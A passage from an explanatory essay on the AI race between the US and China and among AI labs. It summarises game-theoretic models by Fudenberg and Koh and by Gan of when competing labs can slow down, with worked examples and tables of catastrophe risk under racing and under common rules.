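Supporters of racing can reply that the table understates the harm of misplaced trust. If a rival's victory meant permanent domination, holding back alone might be worth −10 instead of 0. Country A would then have to be about 85 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and few American officials are that sure of China.

But a race could also end in catastrophe for both countries. If mutual racing were also worth −10, Country A would do better by holding back whenever there was any chance that its rival would do the same. The two sides of the debate therefore disagree partly about how China would act and partly about whether losing to China would be worse than a race that killed everyone.

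Better verification would help with the first disagreement. Training a frontier model still takes large data centres, which are fairly easy to monitor. Software improvements are harder to see, and over time they will let developers do more with fewer chips, so an agreement would probably be easier to check now than later. But inspections could expose commercial or military secrets, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for punishing a major power that cheats.

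Amodei thinks an agreement must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. According to Kumari, his options range from banning certain dangerous uses of AI to limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad limit on AI progress much harder, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous.

Some cooperation needs little trust. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI system, so American labs could share alignment methods even if China promised nothing in return. The labs would have to choose methods that did not also make Chinese models more capable.

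### How companies use the argument

The China argument is useful to companies because they can use it to present almost any rule that slows them down as a threat to national security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has used it against restrictions on training with copyrighted material. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

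The argument has also helped companies that sell to the military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

Anthropic uses the argument to ask for stricter rules, at least on chips. In a 2025 submission to the US government, it called for a crackdown on chip smuggling and said that American dominance in AI depended on keeping a lead in computing power. Stricter chip controls would also hold back Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying its models. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has lobbied for looser controls.

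These interests don't make the argument false, but Rendall and colleagues think the situation resembles earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat. A fair test of a company's sincerity is whether it would support a rule that slowed all American labs but preserved the country's lead.

### A common rule at home

Such a rule is possible because the leading American labs are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals. A lab that skips three weeks of testing is more likely to fear another American lab than DeepSeek. If every American lab had to run those tests, none would lose ground to the others. The national lead would shrink by three weeks at most, and not at all if the labs kept training their next models in the meantime.

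Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates were asking for in 2025 would affect the race with China by only 1 or 2 per cent. The estimate doesn't cover the much longer waits that Amodei proposed later.

Rules that delay releases are the easiest to reconcile with keeping a national lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held back each model for another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. China might seem to be catching up, because the public would compare its newest models with older American ones, but the real gap could stay the same or grow. American labs would lose some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese companies.

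Rules that slow development itself use up more of the lead, and the loss can grow with each generation of models. If each 60-day wait under Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement delayed progress by the full 60 days, and Chinese labs did not slow down, three generations would use up about six months of the lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

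## Two models of whether rival labs can slow down

An American law could make every lab in the country slow down together. Without one, the labs would have to restrain each other, and it is unclear whether profit-seeking companies can do that. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 bear on this problem. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether two firms can keep to a safe pace without government help. Gan calculates how much faster three labs go when they compete than they would under a common rule.

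The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment in response to each other, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### When two firms can hold each other back

Each firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the safety level. When either firm's capability is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

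A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

If both firms race, they move at speed 1 and pull away from safety. If both pace, they move at speed *g* and stay exactly level with it. Which of these they can sustain depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate. If the danger jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety, the effective hazard is simply that level. It has two cutoffs:

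- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not.

The factor 1 − *g* is the extra speed a firm gains by racing. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. If the hazard is greater than this, both firms would be better off slowing down together. But a firm whose rival will race regardless is hurt by the rival's progress either way, so it gives up the full (1 − *g*)α by slowing down. The hazard must therefore be higher for a firm to slow down alone than for both to prefer slowing down together. When the hazard is between these two cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game.

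### A worked example

Let α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, and let the hazard be 0.9 whenever capability exceeds safety. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the hazard of 0.9 lies between them.

A stream of profits that starts at 1 is worth 1 divided by (discount rate − growth rate + hazard). For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, this gives:

- if both pace, profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 with no danger, and are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400
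- if both race, profits grow at 2 − 1 = 1 under a hazard of 0.9, and are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

Each firm would do 16 per cent better if both paced. But suppose one firm is sure that the other will always race. If it slows to speed 0.5, its rival still exceeds the safety level, so the hazard remains 0.9. The slower firm's profits stop growing, since 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, and are worth 1/(3 + 0.9) = 0.256, about a quarter less than if it had raced.

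A firm with a lead can at least gain some safety by pacing, because its own capability determines the danger until its rival catches up. The paper gives the case of a leader whose capability is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader paces, the rival closes the gap in 0.2 time units, so the leader gives up a permanent advantage for a short period of safety. After discounting, the leader earns profits of 0.150 over that interval and 0.189 from racing on afterwards as an equal. The total of 0.340 is slightly less than the 0.345 from racing at once.

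The same slowdown is worthwhile if the rival will hold back once it has caught up. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, the leader lets it do so when that is worthwhile, and then both keep to the speed of safety. Firms can also sustain pacing by agreeing that if either departs from it, both will race forever. If each sees the other's progress immediately, a firm that cheats gets only 0.345 instead of 0.400.

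Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's restraint can change what its rival does, but not in Tan's, where a player that waits cannot stop its rival from deploying.

However, the firms have to start the pause early. If capability is already above the safety level, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up, and profits do not grow in the meantime. In this example, two evenly matched firms will wait only if capability is less than about 0.06 units above the safety level, a gap that safety closes in about 0.12 time units. If the gap is larger, they prefer to keep racing despite the danger. This result is discouraging if labs have already gone far beyond what safety research can handle.

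Cooperation between firms can also be dangerous. For some parameter values, two firms can earn more by taking turns pushing ahead into danger than by pacing. The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, so the best strategy for the firms may not be best for anyone else. Firms that cared about losses beyond their own profit would pace more readily.

### How long a lab can hide its progress

Labs use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn for months that a lab has broken an agreement to slow down. Suppose that new capability becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and danger, only after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks the agreement can then build up a lead before the other responds.

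The value of cheating in the example has two parts, counted from the moment the hidden progress first takes effect:

1. While the rival is still pacing, the cheat's profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. With discounting and the hazard, the rate in the denominator is 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4.
2. Once the rival responds, both race and the rate is 2.9, but the cheat keeps the lead it has built.

Together these are worth 0.417 − 0.072*e*^(−2.4*L*).

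| Lag (time units) | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing therefore lasts only if firms can hide their progress for no more than about 0.61 time units. The model has no conversion from time units to months, but in that time a racing firm's own progress would more than triple its profits if nothing else changed.

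The lag matters only when the hazard lies between the two cutoffs. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff even if everything is visible. It survives any lag at or above the upper cutoff, because a firm would not want to race even against a rival that never responded.

This gives a commercial argument for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step. If evaluators inside a lab tell outsiders how capable its unreleased models are, they shorten the lag, and an agreement to pace can hold under more conditions. Firms can gain by committing to such disclosure in advance.

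Faster detection does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model from July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can stop but never resume. The danger comes only from development, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they never race past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium, because the firm that stops first loses too much before the other reacts.

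Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other might never stop, whatever happens. A firm can either stop on an agreed date, hoping its rival does too, or keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Quicker news of a rival's stopping reduces the downside of waiting for proof, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

In one of their numerical cases, each firm puts the chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop at only about 8 per cent. The outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive:

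| Average delay | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 time units | The firms may stop together or race to disaster |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | They always race to disaster |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first pays, because a willing rival soon follows |

When trust is low, moderately good monitoring can be worse than poor monitoring. Nobody knows where the real labs would fall in such a table. The result still suggests that an agreement should fix a date on which every lab slows down, and monitoring should be fast enough for a lab to risk slowing down first.

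### Three labs in a takeoff period

Gan models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Three labs each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The safety share is fixed at 5 per cent. Each lab picks a share for capability research and keeps it for the whole period.

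In this model, danger comes from both using powerful systems and training stronger ones. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. If labs move more slowly, they know more about safety at each stage, but they also spend more months exposed to danger. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, each keeps an ordinary business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5.

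The central quantity is the "value of a month", the amount of danger the industry avoids when every lab takes one month longer. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A month worth 1 per cent reduces *H* by 0.01.

A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint value slows them down until another month of delay is worth only 0.25 per cent, the rate at which they discount future profits. Speed benefits the group only by bringing those profits sooner, since one of the labs will win the prize in any case.

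A lab choosing alone also gains 0.25 per cent by finishing a month earlier, and its better odds of winning the prize add 2.5 per cent, for a total of 2.75 per cent. Because the lab accounts for only a third of the industry's danger, delaying by a month avoids only a third as much danger as a common delay would. It will accept the delay only if the value of a month is at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

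| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The unlimited rule comes close to a halt. Labs can finish in 69 months with so little research only because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 2,900-fold by the end. The rule with a 12-month limit is closer to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, but it still leaves a nearly even chance of catastrophe.

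### Is it the prize or the shared danger?

Racing differs from the common rule because labs want to beat one another to the prize and each ignores the harm its speed does to the others. Gan removes these two differences one at a time.

If speed no longer affects who wins, but each lab still ignores the harm to the others, research falls to 0.33 per cent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent. That closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, so the contest for the prize seems to explain 91 per cent of the gap.

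In the other order, the contest accounts for less of the gap. If each lab first takes full account of the danger it creates but still competes for the prize, research falls to 3.1 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 33 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent of the gap to the contest. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds. Removing either cause would therefore prevent most of the race. Policy could target either one, for example by sharing the prize or by making labs liable for the harm they cause. Liability would be hard to enforce after a catastrophe that destroyed the company and the courts.

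### More labs, lone restraint and open publication

When Gan adds labs, each one races harder.

| Number of labs | Value of a month needed to slow a lab | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

Each extra lab adds a rival to take the prize from and reduces each lab's share of the total danger. With four labs, each puts everything except the fixed safety share into research and serves no customers. The model's labs ignore income from customers during the takeoff, although real labs depend on it to pay for their chips.

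Suppose one of three labs cuts its research to the 0.06 per cent that the common rule would require. Its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs followed the same limit. Most of the improvement comes from the careful lab itself, which now adds little danger. Even if its rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent.

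If one lab slows down a little, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. They also slow down a little if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times, where small changes have no effect on rivals, so even the direction of their response is uncertain.

Gan's ideal form of open source would slow the industry to the same pace as a common rule. Every lab publishes each capability finding at once, so all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead by moving faster. With three labs, extra research by one brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and adds a third as much danger. Because both effects shrink by the same proportion, each lab faces the same trade-off between danger and earlier arrival as it would under a common rule.

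Bostrom feared that openness would erase the lead a careful lab needs in order to pause. In Gan's ideal case, no lab needs a lead, because no rival can use a pause to get ahead. But in practice, labs publish late and leave things out. At the strength of contest Gan assumes, even a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by almost 1.6. Labs could also do secret research that builds on what they published, and foreign competitors could use the findings without joining the slowdown. The result therefore supports complete and immediate sharing, but it is weak evidence about the effects of releasing a year-old model.

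### What the White House Accord changes

The White House Accord calls for audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, labs therefore gain as much from speeding up as before and devote the same computing power to research, a result that could be predicted from the accord's terms with little calculation.

The calculations are more useful for showing how far better safety work can make up for speed. Suppose audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs would respond by putting all of the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4 per cent. If safety research instead became 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 per cent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 per cent once labs sped up in response.

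In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and never react to a breach, so a voluntary pledge to go slowly always fails. Such a pledge can hold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* if the danger is great enough and rivals discover breaches quickly. Auditors could help rivals discover breaches sooner by reporting on unreleased models, but the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

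### Changing the assumptions

Gan's main figures for the race are inputs to the model. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". So does the 40 per cent chance of catastrophe under regulation, which Gan uses to work out how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows what would follow if labs raced this fast and the prize motivated them this strongly, but it is not evidence that either is true.

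Gan reports how the results change with the inputs.

| | Baseline | Lower risk | Slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed takeoff | 18 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% | 92% |
| Contest's share, average of both orders | 65% | 44% | 69% |

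The common rule makes the labs much safer in all three cases. The claim that the prize matters more than the shared danger has weaker support, because at the lower risk the harm to others that each lab ignores explains more of the gap, on average, than the prize does.

The method fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, in which case labs would devote more than half their computing power to research even if speed won them nothing. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but not for a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. The method also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, but labs then race even harder if Gan keeps the strength of the contest at its original value.

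Both models depend on how much safety research can achieve. If it achieved nothing, an extra month in Gan's model would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, the same hazard of 0.9 leads to quite different outcomes at different speeds of safety:

| Speed of safety, *g* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not |
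| 0.1 to 0.55 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 0.55 | Pacing is an equilibrium, racing in all circumstances is not |

Slower safety progress also makes secrecy more damaging. If *g* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the longest lag at which pacing remains possible drops from 0.61 to about 0.12 time units.

Nobody has measured how fast safety really advances. Fudenberg and Koh also treat this speed as fixed, although a lab that slows its capability research could use the spare computing power to increase it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this possibility for a single lab, which must keep the danger near or below 1 per cent a month and finish no more than 12 months late. Without protection, the lab's final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes about 17 months if all computing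 power goes to safety and research is as productive as the baseline assumes. The lab has 30 months, so it can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed.

The lab can do this because its computing power quadruples each year. It works only on safety for a year, then follows its original development path, which now takes an eighth of its computing power instead of the half it would have needed a year earlier. It can use the rest to build protection. If real labs used a slowdown this way, safety would advance faster whenever they slowed down, which would make pacing easier to sustain than it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if researchers can learn to control powerful systems only by studying them, much of the early work might be wasted.

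The restriction to two firms is harder to assess. *Racing to Ruin* notes that its result for perfect monitoring extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops knows the others will see it and follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no such extension. With more firms, there are more potential cheats to monitor. Whether extra labs also make an unrestrained race more dangerous depends on the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Gan that they do, but for a different reason. Polborn, one of those colleagues, had reached the opposite result in his own 2025 model, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, which makes different assumptions about the source of the danger.

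A more robust result is that a lab achieves little by slowing down alone, though the models disagree about how little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a firm that is level with a determined racer does not reduce the risk by slowing down. In Gan's model, each lab poses its own danger, and one careful lab achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. If a catastrophe is most likely to come from the most advanced system, a lab's pause therefore helps only if others follow, but if every lab's system might fail in its own way, the pause does some good even if nobody else slows down.
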